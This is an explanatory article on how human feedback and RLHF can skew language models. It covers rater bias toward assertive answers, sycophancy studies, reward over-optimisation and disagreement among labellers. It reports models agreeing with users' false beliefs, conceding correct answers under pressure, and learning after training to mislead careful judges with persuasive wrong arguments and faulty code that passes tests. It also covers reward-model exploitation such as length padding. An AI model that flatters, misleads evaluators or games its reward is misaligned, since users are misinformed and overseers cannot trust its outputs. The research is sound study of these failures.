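In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), crowd workers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Other workers marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's expected score by 0.95 points. Making false claims and misrepresenting the prompt each lowered it by at most 0.35 points.

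The workers who looked for errors also missed many of them, especially in confident answers. In another experiment, the team told models to write either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows how often the workers and the team found factual errors. The ranges cover two kinds of error, false claims and misrepresentations of the prompt.

| Instruction to the model | Error rate according to crowd workers | Error rate according to the researchers |
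|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7–9% | 13–15% |
| None | 4–5% | 15–20% |
| Write assertively | 2–3% | 19–25% |

Assertive answers contained the most factual errors, but crowd workers found the fewest errors in them. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although good answers may tend to sound more assertive. Longer answers also scored better, until they became repetitive.

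A developer could give labellers a list of errors to check for. When Hosking and colleagues did this, overall scores became more closely related to almost every kind of error on the list. But the crowd workers in the table had the same list and still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. The list seems to affect how much weight people give to an error more than how likely they are to find it.

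Labellers comparing two answers can favour the one that sounds more confident, so repeated training on their choices can make a model more assertive than any labeller. SFT also copies confident mistakes from demonstrations, but it doesn't involve choosing one demonstration over another because it sounds more confident.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

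"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons to see whether they encourage sycophancy. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

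Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because each sycophantic answer was the one a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were short and gave no reasons. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

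Agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade three sets of human comparisons on how far the answers agreed with users' claims and whether those claims deserved agreement. The last column gives the gap between the first two percentages for mistaken claims about morals or relationships.

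| Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with people in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The variation in the last column suggests that a developer could reduce the bias by changing who makes the comparisons and how they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

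In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Those ratings came from users reacting to answers about their own lives and opinions, so the episode is weaker evidence about paid labellers, who compare answers to someone else's question.

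### How training amplifies a small bias

A slight preference for agreement among labellers can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and labellers choose the agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time. The score difference is ln(56/44), or about 0.24. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of agreeing are about 11 times higher, so it agrees 74 per cent of the time. SFT on demonstrations from people who agreed 20 per cent of the time would have left the rate at 20 per cent.

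Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens if answers of each kind differ in score. At the optimum, the odds of agreement are multiplied by

(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers)

The averages are over answers the model wrote before training. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, which is lower than the 0.5 for corrections.

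| β | Average for agreeing answers | Average for corrections | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.035 | 1.051 | 19.8% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 1.65 | 30.6% |

Training with a strong KL penalty makes the model slightly less sycophantic, as the average scores would suggest. With a weaker penalty, the few charming answers dominate and agreement with users rises by half. A reward model that scores corrections higher on average can therefore produce a more sycophantic policy.

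To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Sharma and colleagues' results were also mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced two of them.

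Sycophancy was also present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT contribute to it. A labeller who shares a user's misconception will write it into a demonstration. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this problem affects comparisons most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena works that way and had the largest gap for mistaken moral claims, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for this to confirm their suspicion.

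They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The amount is β times the logarithm of the ratio above, or about 0.57 in the example when β is 1. This returns agreement to exactly 20 per cent, and they prove that no other policy that avoids an increase in agreement is closer to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The penalty does not reduce the original 20 per cent. It also requires a program that can detect when an answer agrees with a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. They did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

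### Rubrics and AI judges

Another remedy is to replace people with a language model that follows a written rubric. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version by adding a request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-n sampling with this modified reward model consistently chose less sycophantic answers. On the hardest misconceptions, when a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers, the unmodified reward model chose a sycophantic one about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25 per cent of the time, apparently because some batches contained no better answer.

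A rubric can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B with one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite.

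| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.9% |

The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. It was still growing when training stopped. However, these values were hand-picked, and the effects of 20 randomly chosen ones went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree too readily, but the average effect was only 3 points. It also gives little reason to expect better wording alone to remove sycophancy, since the model still agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time under the rubrics that discouraged these values.

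### Answers that fool careful judges

The raters discussed so far were mostly giving opinions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were trying to find the right answer and earned more when they did. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right and could consult the story. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

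Each model was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations or reference programs, then with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Human verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
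| Story questions | Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models hardly became more accurate. People used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they were not making less effort. The SFT model also invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant or contradicted the model's own argument. After reinforcement learning, the arguments were more consistent and cited convincing statistics. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

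Only one of the three rewards came from comparisons, so the experiment is mainly about optimising for imperfect approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the story results. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

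Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full stories. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

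This makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF would mislead people as much as the original figures suggest. The measurements of people's mistakes are still valid, and they show what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Labellers are in much the same position when they lack the time or expertise to check a claim. Demonstrations don't solve this, since the SFT models were about as inaccurate, although their mistakes were easier to spot.

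Other models can help judges find such mistakes. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. These are large improvements in judging, but neither result measures a policy trained on the judges' verdicts. Wen and colleagues caution that few such methods have been tested on errors as misleading as those in their study. For instance, a detector that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs in their study.

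### Exploiting the reward model

Even if labellers made no mistakes, the reward model would still make some. Suppose it is trained on summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the longer ones are usually better. It may then give a high score to a padded summary of 80 words, although labellers saw none that long. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, so it tends to find these errors. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising but true quality falls.

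In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the "gold" reward model that replaced human judges labelled the comparisons for training a second reward model, and the policy then learned from the second one. The researchers could therefore check the gold score at any time. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. For reinforcement learning, its change followed the formula

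R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative, a − b − b ln d, to zero gives a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The whole improvement has gone when d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far. In terms of KL divergence, that is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, the curve looks like this:

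| KL divergence | Change in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 1.36 |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

Larger policies started out better and gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their learned and gold scores was about the same. A more capable policy therefore doesn't by itself protect against this gap. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with human judges in 2020. As they trained summarisers harder against the reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the summaries that scored highest were the ones people liked least.

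*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the same formula fits DPO's win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 judged the answers, so its biases may have affected the curve.

Length is one of the easiest features to exploit, and smaller models relied on it more. The same experiments tested a length penalty during training, which changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not prevent the later decline and may have made it worse. Correcting for length after training, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives a fairer estimate of quality but doesn't change the model. A developer can stop training near the peak, but finding the peak requires new human judgements because the learned score can't be used to locate it.

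SFT avoids this problem because it doesn't search for answers that score well. The problem returns when a developer infers a reward from demonstrations, as it did in the PARED experiment, where answers grew longer.

### When people want different things

Three labellers are enough to break the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that everyone shares one scale of quality.

| Labeller | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
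|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. No scores can agree with all three majorities, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, so the reward model learns nothing from them, even though each labeller's preferences are clear. It predicts a 50 per cent chance that a labeller sides with the majority on any pair, when the true figure is 67 per cent.

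One alternative is to predict the winner of each pair directly and look for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2023 that takes this approach. In the example, this policy would give each answer a third of the time. Fine-tuning on demonstrations would produce the same mixture if each labeller wrote their favourite answer.

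Even when people's preferences fit on one scale, maximising the score can suppress minority preferences. If 51 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee, a policy that only maximises the score will always recommend tea. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. A KL penalty reduces the collapse but doesn't make the policy match people's preferences. If the starting model recommends each drink half the time, the optimal policy recommends tea 60 per cent of the time with β at 0.1 and 98 per cent of the time with β at 0.01. The starting model's bias can also survive. If people are evenly split but the starting model recommends coffee 90 per cent of the time, the scores are equal and the optimal policy still recommends coffee 90 per cent of the time. The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured after RLHF can therefore include a loss of minority opinions.

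Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y | x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more answers. The optimal policy is then proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, so if people split 51 to 49 between two answers, the model does too. Used directly, the bonus made a small model write gibberish, perhaps because there are so many possible strings to spread the probability over. A version restricted to natural-looking text reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's predicted preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The reward model's predictions may still misrepresent what people want.

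Matching the split makes sense only for some questions. Few developers would want a model to be careless as often as its labellers are. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right treatment depends on the labellers' role. If they are applying the developer's policy, the developer can overrule them. If they are providing evidence about a fact, a majority vote may be reasonable. But if they are showing what a community finds offensive, the split is part of the answer, and discarding the minority's judgements makes the data less accurate. If they have a say as representatives of the public, the developer has to decide how to combine their choices fairly. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question.

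A developer could also tailor answers to each user, but this can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of the user before prompts designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Such agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. Describing someone other than the user made little difference.
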